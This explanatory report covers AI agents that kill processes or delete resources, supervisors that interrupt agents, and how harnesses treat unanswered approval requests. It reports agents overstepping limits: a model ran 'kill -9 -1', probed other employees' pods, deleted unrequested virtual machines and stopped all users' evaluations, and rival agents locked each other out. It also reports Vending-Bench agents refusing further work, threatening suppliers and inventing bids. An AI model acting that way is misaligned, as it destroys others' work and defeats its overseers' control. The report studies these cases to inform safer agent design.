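An agent can also act both too early and too broadly, as may have happened in a case OpenAI described in July 2026. An internal model built for very long tasks had many stuck file searches, and every shell command it entered hung, so it ran "kill -9 -1".

The 9 stands for SIGKILL, which ends a program at once. The next number normally identifies one process, but −1 stands for every process the sender has permission to signal. On Linux, the only exceptions are the sender and the system's first process.

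The command would have killed the stuck searches and everything else the model's account was running on that pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs programs). That includes the model's shell, any background jobs, and possibly the program the harness used to run the model's commands. None of these could have saved their work first. If the model had administrator rights, the command would also have killed other accounts' processes on the pod. It might not have fixed the hang, because a search waiting for an unresponsive disk may not die until the disk responds.

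In the event, the command timed out and did nothing, apparently because of the same hang that had prompted it.

OpenAI calls the searches stuck but doesn't explain why. A search of a large network disk can take hours, so they may only have been slow. Even if they had hung, the model needed to end only the searches. It couldn't list the processes because every command in its shell hung, but it could still have reported the problem to its user. OpenAI notes that earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction in their environment, but this one often kept trying.

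The incident took place in a test. OpenAI had paused internal access to the model after earlier misbehavior, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions, and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones but missed this command, which OpenAI rated as low in severity, like everything else the new safeguards missed. That rating seems fair as a measure of the damage, since there was none. It is less reassuring about the model's judgment, because the command would have worked if the machine had still been responding.

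### A late delivery that looked like a failure

The clearest timing errors come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which agents ran a vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and ordered stock from suppliers by email. A sub-agent did the physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine. The simulation ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

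When runs with the stronger models went wrong, they usually did so in the same way:

1. The agent ordered goods and received a confirmation with an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, it assumed that the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock the machine.
3. The delivery came later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error because the items weren't in storage.
4. The agent concluded that something had broken and set about fixing it.

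The agent jumped to a conclusion twice, first that the order had succeeded and then that it had failed. It could have solved the problem by checking the inventory again later or by waiting for the email that announces each delivery.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest average score in the benchmark, also had a run that collapsed after about 18 simulated days. The agent could not stock its machine and wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team that did not exist, and then declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI and refused to do any more work. By then it had lost $24 to fees and still had $476, enough to pay them for almost eight months.

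Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened its supplier after checking its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and deciding that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day and continued long after the goods had arrived. Its early messages gave 30 days' notice of legal action, and the notice period shrank to one second. After 77 days of fees, it was demanding $30,926.50, more than a hundred times the $272.50 it had paid.

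Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run after announcing that its business had failed and producing almost nothing useful for more than 800 messages. It eventually noticed that the delivery email was dated after its own attempt to stock the machine, which it could have checked hundreds of messages earlier. It then asked the sub-agent to try again and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson considered whether these breakdowns happened because the agents' memory had filled up. Across nine models, the day memory filled correlated only weakly with the day sales stopped (0.17). When they took away the pressure to make money by removing the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day, which is the opposite error.

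*Vending-Bench* is good evidence that an agent can mistake a delay for a failure and then escalate, but not of how often current agents do so, because the models are old, each had only five runs, and Backlund and Petersson chose their excerpts to illustrate the breakdowns. More recent models have caused concern in vending simulations for reasons other than misreading delays. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of that model knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier hadn't billed it for.

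### Permission to stop one thing, applied to another

In the two best-documented cases of agents killing working processes, a person had asked the agent to stop or delete something. The agent stopped something else as well or instead, and slowness was not a factor in either case.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an incident from the company's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorized the model to delete three remote virtual machines, labeled 1, 2 and 3 in the card. The model didn't find them in the part of the system it searched, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them, and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this may have destroyed unsaved work on machine 6, and it stopped after the user objected.

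The model had seen that three names were missing. Someone might have already deleted those machines, they might have been in another part of the system, or the user might have gotten the names wrong. None of these explanations would justify deleting three other machines, and the processes running on the substitutes were evidence that somebody was using them. The agent had every reason to think the processes it killed were alive, so a better test for hangs would not have helped.

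Another incident in OpenAI's account of its long-running model began similarly, when the model noticed that something it had been using was gone. It logged in to other pods belonging to the same owner and tried to enter other employees' pods for no good reason. It doesn't seem to have killed anything, but in both incidents the agent responded to a missing item by going through other people's machines, when asking the user might have cleared it up.

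In the incident at Anthropic, a researcher asked an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one server evaluation that no longer produced useful results. The model also took down every similar evaluation, including those of all other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic lists this among the severe incidents from testing, all of which involved versions that came before some of its most effective safety training.

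Here a person had judged, apparently correctly, that the job was no longer worth running. The agent's mistake was stopping other jobs too. Anthropic doesn't describe the command, but this is an easy mistake to make on a shared server. A command that ends every job whose name contains "evaluation" works if there is only one such job, but if there are fifty, it ends all of them, including other people's. The agent needs to find the identifier of the intended job and check who owns it, which takes a few seconds.

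### Three agents with conflicting orders

Agents may also kill a process because it is in their way. After seeing similar behavior in real use, Anthropic tested this in an experiment published in August 2026. Three copies of the same model were told to migrate the same server program from Python, each to a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each copy worked from its own machine on a fourth machine that all three shared. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

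In Anthropic's tests, agents' work kept getting undone by other agents with different instructions. An agent could also have explained this by a crash, an automatic restore from a backup, or an attack. But all the models tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They then disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes.

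As in a false suspicion, the agents settled too soon on one of several possible causes for what they observed and acted on it forcefully. But their mistake was about motive. They knew that the rival processes were working and killed them for that reason. Waiting longer wouldn't have resolved the conflict either, because one program can't end up in three languages.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. An episode ended by *force* if an agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one refused to go on, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a solution. The rest never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Many of the truces happened because the agents recognized that their instructions conflicted. They then cleaned up what they had done to each other and asked a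 person to step in.

Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% suggests, because the truces include some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview in which one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic observes that more capable models can take forceful action faster and aren't necessarily better at coordinating. Truces also didn't always serve the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers gave up the migrations their instructions required, without any user's agreement.

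When it considered cutting off the others' access, at least one agent, running on Mythos Preview, noted that this would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would make the server unusable.

The experiment shows that an agent may repeatedly kill healthy processes when another agent's work interferes with its own. Anthropic designed the instructions to conflict, so the experiment can't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

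### How often models take destructive actions

Both companies have tried to measure how often their models do serious damage while pursuing a user's goal. Their results range from a fraction of a percent to well over 10%, mainly because the tests put models in very different situations.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in scenarios where the model takes over a task partway through. The task is hard to finish without side effects, time is short, and no person is available to help. Another model simulates the computer's response to each command. Graders count the model as *destructive* if it disrupts other users or services, and *ineffective* if it gives up without looking properly for a safe way to do the job. These failures correspond roughly to acting too soon and giving up too soon. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of cases and ineffective in another 0.5%, a significant improvement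 on the earlier Claude models tested.

The number of incidents a 0.3% rate would cause depends on how often real work presents such a temptation. If one session in a hundred did, there would be about three destructive actions in 100,000 sessions. Growing use can also hide an improvement. If the rate halves while people use the model ten times as much, the number of incidents rises fivefold. Anthropic gives increased use as the main reason it recorded more incidents with Mythos Preview even though its tests showed less reckless behavior. A smaller part of the increase came from worse behavior in early versions.

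A second test at Anthropic used records of real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, such as deleting files, forcing changes to a project's history or killing jobs without explicit permission. Researchers cut each record off just before the destructive action and let Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each choose what to do next. Both models acted destructively in fewer than half the cases, and Mythos Preview did so less often than Opus 4.6. The size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used.

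This test explicitly includes killed jobs but doesn't count them separately. It also doesn't measure how common destructive actions are, because Anthropic selected sessions in which one had already occurred.

OpenAI's test concerns overwritten data. The testers put a user's own changes into the files on which the model had to work, and checked whether they survived. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

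| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The second column matters because a model can avoid overwriting anything by doing nothing. Sol equals GPT-5.5 on that measure, although OpenAI had trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without the extra cautionary instructions that earlier models received. These scores don't show that GPT-5.6 is more destructive than Claude, even though they look far worse than Anthropic's 0.3%, because the tests use different tasks and count different kinds of damage.

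To estimate how its models behave in everyday use, OpenAI replayed coding sessions from its staff. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued from the same points, while another model simulated the computer's responses. An automated monitor then graded the results from 0 to 4. A grade of 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. Examples include deleting cloud data without approval and turning off monitoring systems.

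Sol reached grade 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. It suspects the increase is partly due to the model being more persistent when it reasons at length, and it has seen stronger effects when the instructions emphasize persistence. Telling an agent not to give up may keep it watching a slow job, but may also encourage it to force its way past an obstacle.

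The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the simulation was good but not perfect. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Second, the monitor relies on the tested model's written reasoning. In a separate test, OpenAI found that Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 does, which makes destructive actions easier to detect. Part of the measured increase could therefore come from better detection, though OpenAI doesn't suggest this.

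Newer models aren't reliably more careful. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes an audit in which other models ran about 2,900 investigations of each Claude model. One measure was *reckless tool use*, which means consequential actions that go beyond the request and may be hard to undo. Mythos 5 did slightly worse on this measure than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, but much better than Sonnet 4.6.

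Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during reckless or destructive actions and concluded that the model is aware, as it acts, that these actions are transgressive. If so, most of them are not timing errors, because an agent that believed a process was dead would have no reason to regard killing it as a transgression.

### Why nobody can say how often agents kill too soon

One way to sort the cases is to ask what would have happened if the agent had waited longer. This comparison also includes the ten-hour training run that an agent killed in InnovatorBench.

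| Case | Would waiting have avoided the harm? | What else might have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late delivery in *Vending-Bench* | Yes | Checking the inventory again |
| Training run in InnovatorBench | Yes | Comparing the finishing time with the time left |
| Hung shell at OpenAI | Only if the searches were slow, not hung | Ending only the searches |
| Substituted virtual machines | No | Asking about the missing names |
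| Evaluations of all users | No | Checking who owned each job |
| Conflicting migrations | No | Asking the users which migration they wanted |

Only two of the six cases are clear timing errors, and in *Vending-Bench* the agents had no process to kill. Scope errors have done most of the recorded damage to other people's work, so perhaps designers should worry about scope instead, but these cases don't show that premature kills are rare.

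These cases are public because they were dramatic or because somebody complained. Suppose an agent kills a healthy 20-minute build after 10 minutes, then restarts it with a longer time limit and succeeds. The user loses ten minutes and sees what looks like ordinary troubleshooting. An agent could do this every day without it appearing in a system card, because nobody reports it and, with the first build gone, nobody can prove that it would have finished.

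The companies' measurements would probably also miss an agent killing its own slow process too early. Anthropic's replay test looks for jobs killed "without explicit permission", and OpenAI's grade 3 requires an action the user would strongly object to. An agent that kills its own slow build has permission to do so, and few users would object strongly. Tests of waiting miss this behavior for a different reason. SentinelBench, for example, recorded when agents stopped watching but gave them nothing to kill. None of these sources gives a rate for premature kills, and the 0.3% for Mythos Preview is not an upper limit on that rate because it covers actions that disrupt other people.

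The best records might come from systems in which one agent must decide whether another is stuck. Gas Town, programmer Steve Yegge's system for running groups of coding agents, worked this way. Its *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain* explains that an ordinary program ran a check every three minutes. The program could detect whether an agent's session was alive, but not whether the agent was stuck or just thinking, so it called on an agent named Boot, which started afresh each time, to check on Deacon, a long-running agent that monitored the rest.

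According to Gas Town's *Dog Infrastructure*, Boot's response depended on the age of Deacon's last heartbeat. Boot did nothing for the first 5 minutes, nudged Deacon between 5 and 15 minutes if there was unread mail, and woke Deacon after 15 minutes. Deacon wrote its heartbeat only at the start of each patrol, so a healthy patrol that took 16 minutes would have looked stuck. An unnecessary wake-up interrupts the agent's work but needn't destroy it.

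These documents describe how the watchdog should behave but give no count of how often it was wrong. Gas Town is no longer active. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Yegge writes that he intended it to be reusable but only ever used it to build itself. By his account, it worked brilliantly up to Claude Opus 4.6 and stopped working with Opus 4.7, which always tried to adjust Gas Town instead of starting real work. Yegge mentions other problems but doesn't say whether Boot woke agents that were only thinking.

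## When should an agent interrupt another agent or stop waiting for a person?

An agent should interrupt another agent only if doing so is likely to save more work than it ruins. In the experiments so far, that was rarely true unless the other agent usually failed when left alone. A person's silence never counts as permission, however long it lasts. The agent should leave the step awaiting approval undone and get on with other work, unless the person agreed beforehand to let it proceed.

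### Why a working agent is harder to judge than a job

A quiet agent may be hung, or its model may be reasoning without sending output. Joshi notes that silent reasoning looks the same on screen as a dead connection to the model provider. Some harnesses treat about 30 seconds of silence as a fault, which suits only models that send output while they reason. Joshi recommends longer limits for models that reason silently, although a dead connection may then go unnoticed for three to five minutes.

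An agent's progress is also harder to judge than a migration's. A migration's row counter normally only rises, but an agent may follow a wrong approach for several steps before it notices the mistake and switches to one that works. The agent can seem lost to an observer who checks before then.

Looking can also do harm. Reading a row counter doesn't affect the migration, but a message to an agent becomes part of the text from which its model works. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, stopped models partway through mathematics and programming problems and inserted a message:

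- When the message forced an immediate answer, models often went on reasoning inside the answer. On harder problems, this made some answers up to ten times as long as usual.
- When it asked them to hurry, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave wrong answers. Accuracy on the harder problems fell by up to 30%.
- When it corrected a detail of the problem, models often doubted the correction and carried on as before. Accuracy fell by up to 60% if the correction came late.

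Adding a sentence to confirm that the correction came from the user fixed the last problem on two easier sets of math questions, but only partly fixed it on harder ones. The models were mostly open ones answering a single question, so this is indirect evidence about agents. Still, a supervisor that tells a quiet agent to hurry up is sending the kind of message that caused problems in these tests.

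### The condition under which stepping in helps

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a supervisor that interrupts agents while they work. It relied on a small model, the *critic*, trained to predict from an agent's latest step whether the task would end in failure. On tasks it had not seen, the critic predicted a higher chance of failure for a step from a failed run than for one from a successful run about 94% of the time. The supervisor stepped in when the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, up to three times per task. One version undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, while the other kept the action and added a warning.

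Whether this helps depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of tasks on which the agent fails when left alone. The *recovery rate* r is the share of those failures that the supervisor turns into successes, and the *disruption rate* d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Out of N tasks, the supervisor rescues p × r × N and spoils (1 − p) × d × N, so the success rate changes by

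p × r − (1 − p) × d.

This is positive only if

p > d ÷ (r + d).

The threshold has the same form as Ling and Sheng's rule for killing a process. Here, a false alarm causes disruption and a miss leads to lost recoveries.

In one run, an agent using the model Qwen-3-8B answered 58 of 100 questions correctly on its own. With the supervisor, 7 of its 42 failures became successes (r ≈ 17%) and 11 of its 58 successes became failures (d ≈ 19%). At those rates, intervening would improve the score only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time on its own. This agent failed 42% of the time, and its score dropped from 58 to 54.

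In a pilot with 50 simulated household chores, the supervisor rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). At these rates, interrupting helps only if the agent would fail more than 82% of the time. The agent failed on 89% of the chores, which left few successes to ruin, so the formula gives a gain of almost 5 percentage points. With the same r and d, an agent that fails only 30% of the time would lose about 36 points.

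The full tests used three benchmarks: HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles; GAIA, a set of research tasks for assistants; and ALFWorld, the household simulation. Each model worked alone and with four versions of the supervisor:

| Benchmark | Model | Success alone | Success with a supervisor, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
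| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

No version improved any model's score on HotPotQA or GAIA, and every version lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by at least 25 points. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, the best versions raised the three models' scores by 2.8, 1.1 and 0.5 points. Vasudev and colleagues put gains in such conditions at roughly 1 to 3 points. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant but close to the smallest effect the test could detect, and some versions slightly lowered the other two models' scores.

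A more accurate critic would not have made much difference. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 51% of tasks with the critic and 49% in a comparable run with equally frequent interruptions at random. Even a supervisor that stepped in only on tasks the agent was going to fail would have added just 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added about 7 to 11 points without interrupting the agent, but it doubles the computing and needs a reliable way to pick.

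The critic did harm by interrupting too early. Every task it caused the agent to fail was one the agent would have solved within its first two steps. In one case, the agent immediately knew which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic objected. The agent then began a search, the critic objected again, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

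Forbidding early interventions recovers 2 or 3 points on tasks that agents usually solve, but it doesn't help in general. On ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B scored 5.8% without a supervisor, and 4.3% and 5.8% with supervisors that could intervene only late.

The condition is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of results used to calculate r and d. Researchers need to test whether rates from a small pilot carry over to later work. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, but an agent that fails 89% of the time would succeed on only about five of 50 tasks per run, which is too few to estimate d well. Their pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA are also puzzling. The 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions listed for Qwen-3-8B would be a clear gain, but its success rate fell in all eight comparisons. The success rates in the table are therefore firmer evidence than the estimates of r and d.

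The supervisor's message was also poor because it warned that the action might lead to failure and asked the agent to reconsider, but didn't identify a problem. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' Receipt tool helped agents by passing on the question a program was asking. But more detail can also lower success. When the supervisor sent an explanation written by the agent's own model, MiniMax-M2.1's success fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Qwen-3-8B's rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but was still below the 57.0% it reached alone.

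These experiments tested corrections, but the condition also covers a supervisor that kills an agent and starts a new one. If each new attempt fails with probability p, then r is 1 − p and d is p, so the threshold is p. Killing agents at random therefore leaves the success rate unchanged and wastes the time already spent. Killing an agent raises the success rate only if the supervisor has evidence that the current run is more likely to fail than a new one.

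### How often agents recover on their own

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after an agent makes a mistake and nobody steps in. They collected 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. In one record, the agent had to enter a departure airport on an airline's site but typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar. It noticed one step later and was back on the airline's site three steps after that.

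Of 1,403 errors, 725 disappeared without outside help, including 54.8% of those on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on web tasks. Recovery took a median of two steps on desktop tasks, where the slowest took 78, and three on web tasks, where the slowest took 48. In 172 cases the agent recovered without showing that it had noticed the error, so a supervisor can't rely on the agent to announce that it is correcting itself.

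On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. A supervisor tuned to one model may therefore interrupt that model's successor too early or too late.

A short wait is a fairly good way to tell which errors will disappear without help. Of 1,000 errors on desktop tasks, about 548 will disappear, at least half of them within two steps. That leaves roughly 726 errors or fewer, of which at most 274 will still disappear, so the chance of unaided recovery falls from 55% to about 38% or less.

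Applying Vasudev and colleagues' condition to single errors instead of whole tasks shows the benefit of waiting. Stepping in as soon as an error appears helps on balance only if the recovery rate is more than 1.2 times the disruption rate. Two steps later, it needs to be only about 0.6 times the disruption rate. The rates from the 100-question run, 17% and 19%, would miss the first threshold but meet the second. However, nobody has measured either rate on these desktop tasks, because Duan and colleagues studied existing records without testing any interventions.

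A supervisor also shouldn't wait indefinitely, because one persistent error can be enough to make a task fail. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, but 18.0% of those on which they recovered from only some, about the same as when they recovered from none. The supervisor should therefore look for errors that the agent won't fix.

It is difficult to predict which errors will persist. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that uses the agent's last five steps. When it predicted that an error would persist, it was right about 70% of the time, and it caught between 59% and 75% of the persistent errors, depending on the model. If a supervisor stepped in on every such prediction, about 30% of its interruptions would reach an agent that was about to recover. That rate may be acceptable for a question, a hint or a wake-up like those from Gas Town's Boot, but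 it is high for killing an agent.

### What a person's silence means

If the agent asks the migration's owner whether to stop it and gets no reply, the owner may be asleep, may not have seen the message, or may still be thinking. A sleeping owner who would refuse is as quiet as one who would agree, so the agent can infer almost nothing about the answer from the silence. A longer silence doesn't make the owner more likely to consent, even though it does make a process more likely to be hung.

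An agent should not treat silence as permission, mainly because somebody added the approval step to keep the agent from relying on its own judgment there. If silence counted as approval, the check would disappear whenever nobody was watching. Acting wrongly can also do more harm than waiting, since a delayed deletion can still go ahead tomorrow but a mistaken one may be permanent.

Waiting for approval stalls work. If an agent asks at 6 p.m. and the owner approves at 9 a.m. the next day, the job is delayed 15 hours, even if the decision takes ten seconds. Too many requests can also undermine the safeguard. Joshi suspects, from a single observation, that harmless requests push people toward settings that let the agent proceed without asking.

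An agent that mistakes silence for a refusal may look for another route to the same result. According to Joshi, a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. Some harnesses can cause this mistake by reporting a refusal to the model when a person stops the agent's turn or the program shuts down with a request still open. An accurate message would be that nobody answered and the action didn't take place.

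An agent that treats silence as a failure may resend its request. The owner then has two open requests, and an answer meant for one may be applied to the other. To prevent this, Joshi proposes giving every request its own identifier and rejecting answers to requests that are no longer open. If nobody is there to answer, as in a scheduled overnight job, Joshi would have the harness refuse the request at once and explain why, so the agent doesn't wait for a reply that can't come.

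### How products handle an approval that times out

Many products keep waiting for a person to respond. Joshi found no time limit in four of five harnesses. Claude Code's documentation says that a request for approval "can stay pending indefinitely", and describes how developers can shut the program down and resume the saved session when the answer arrives. Rivet's *Approvals* describes a service that used to give up after 15 minutes and now keeps requests open for up to about 24.8 days.

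Others treat a lack of response as a refusal. Under the sample settings in its *exec approvals*, the agent program OpenClaw denies a command if it can't get an answer. It reports a timeout to the agent as a reason for denial. AWS advises developers to send an expired request to a second reviewer or a manager, or to fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the operation.

A sample program for Microsoft's Agent Framework, in El Bruno's *what happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026), repeats its approval request if nobody answers within five seconds. It asks up to five times, so a person has 25 seconds in all to respond. This is enough for a demonstration, but someone away from their desk for a few minutes would miss every request.

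Google's coding agent Jules treats a user's silence as consent to its plan. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan and Jules starts work. A later check makes this easier to defend, since ITPro's *Google's new Jules coding agent is free to use for anyone* reports that Jules makes no permanent change to the code until a person approves it. Google has also added a second agent to criticize plans that no person reviews. This agent can't give the user's permission, but it may catch bad plans, and Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates.

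A harness can also avoid much of the delay by holding up only the step that needs approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that saves the exact request, gives the agent a reference number and lets it work on other tasks. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system for organizing groups of agents. If a question passes its deadline without an answer, it stays open and goes to the superior of the agent responsible. The superior can ask for clarification or assign the work to another agent, but the system doesn't mark a missing answer as accepted.

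Saving a request is risky because it can go out of date before the owner approves it. If the agent proposes a deletion at 6 p.m. and the owner approves it at 9 a.m., the table may have gained new records overnight. The slow Enactor's plan went out of date in a similar way in Amazon's 2025 outage. The agent should therefore check again, just before it acts, that the facts behind the request still hold.

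Whether an agent can take a step without waiting for an answer depends mainly on whether someone can reverse it. Lecture slides from UT Austin suggest notifying people about reversible changes to shared work, getting a person's approval of the exact action for consequential ones such as sending an email, and requiring two people for destructive ones such as deleting data. Under such a rule, an agent waiting to hear about the migration could read its log and draft a recovery plan, but couldn't kill the migration. The owner can also consent beforehand, for example by writing, "If I don't answer within an hour, stop it," so that the agent doesn't have to interpret the silence.

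### How sure an agent should be before acting without asking

When a decision doesn't need approval, the agent must judge whether to consult a person. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent refer a decision to a person when its confidence falls below a set threshold, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This works only if the threshold is sensible and the agent's confidence is accurate.

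DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested both. Their "escalate" is referral in the terms used here. If a referral costs c and a wrong action costs w, an agent with probability P of being right should expect a cost of (1 − P) × w from acting. Referral is cheaper if

P < 1 − c ÷ w.

If a mistake costs four times as much as a referral, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% sure.

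Eight models made yes-or-no predictions based on records of real decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model received a hint with a stated accuracy, made its prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or refer it. From the results, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model would refer half of its decisions:

| Model | Accuracy at which it refers half its decisions |
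|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would refer more than half of its decisions even with a perfect hint. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models weren't told how bad a mistake or a referral would be. But two models from the same company can behave very differently, and size doesn't predict which will be more cautious. For example, an agent that usually asks would usually act without asking if GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5-nano.

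The models also misjudged their own accuracy. Without the hint, they were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its errors ranged from 38 points too low to 27 too high.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a mistake costs four times as much as a referral, let them reason at greater length, or did both. The table shows how often each made the cheaper choice:

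| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B the penalties for mistakes and referrals made little difference until it also had room to work out what they implied. Training it on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to between 98% and 100%, even on a type of decision the examples did not include. When it was not given a probability, however, its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when the penalty for a mistake was four times that for a referral. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. The training had taught it to use a stated probability, which an agent watching a silent migration seldom has.

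The study also assumes that a referral carries a fixed penalty and always gets an answer. Suppose the agent is 84% sure that its migration has hung, and a wrong kill is 20 times as bad as interrupting the owner with a quick question. The agent would need to be 95% sure to kill the migration, so it should ask. If the owner is asleep and a night's delay makes the referral five times as bad, the threshold falls to 75%, and under the same formula the agent should kill the migration. That is reasonable if the agent has the authority to stop the job. If it needs the owner's permission, the greater harm from waiting is a reason to find someone else who can give it.

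## What should an agent do when a process goes silent?

An agent should inspect a silent process before interfering with it. It should then use a plan it made before the job began to decide whether to wait, ask the owner or stop the job. Experiments support several of these steps separately, but none of the studies described here tested the whole procedure. Its exact times and limits are partly based on judgement.

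### Before the migration starts

The agent should first write down what it will need to know if the migration goes quiet:

- **Usual duration.** In the example, 90% of healthy runs finish within 25 minutes and 99% within 60. The agent should take such figures from records, because the models Garikaparthi tested were poor at estimating durations.
- **A sign of progress**, such as the row counter, and what exactly it counts. Heartbeats aren't enough, as Lou and colleagues found.
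- **The process number and start time**, so that the agent can later stop this job and no other.
- **The owner**, and what the owner allows the agent to do without asking.
- **The cost of a restart.** A quick restart and a five-hour database restore call for very different time limits.

The agents that shut down other people's evaluations and virtual machines did so without finding out whose they were. Recording the owner and the process number might prevent such mistakes, though no experiment shows that it does.

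The note should go in a file, because harnesses summarize long conversations. Joshi lists decisions and measured facts among the hardest things to recover from a summary.

The agent should then start the migration in the background, with a time limit of at least two hours, and send its output to a log. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a simple harness whose instructions recommend such a log so that the model can read partial output.

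### The migration, minute by minute

At minute 1, the agent should check whether the migration is waiting for input. It can't reliably predict this from the command. Yang and colleagues trained programs to make this prediction, and on unfamiliar commands the best one had an average precision below 0.5, where 1 is perfect.

At minute 12, half of all healthy runs are still going, so the agent doesn't need to act on silence. It can wait until minute 25, when the chance of a hang has reached 34%, to do its first full inspection. In that inspection, it reads the row counter twice, a minute apart, checks the database's active operations and locks, and tries a small write to a scratch table.

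| What the agent finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The migration has exited | Read the exit status and check the tables |
| It is waiting for an answer | Answer if its instructions settle the question, and otherwise ask the owner |
| The row counter is advancing | Wait, and use the rate to choose the next check |
| Another user holds a lock it needs | Wait, and tell the owner who holds the lock |
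| The test write stalls too | Leave the migration alone and report a database problem |
| The counter is still, for no visible reason | Ask the owner, and check again at minute 60 |

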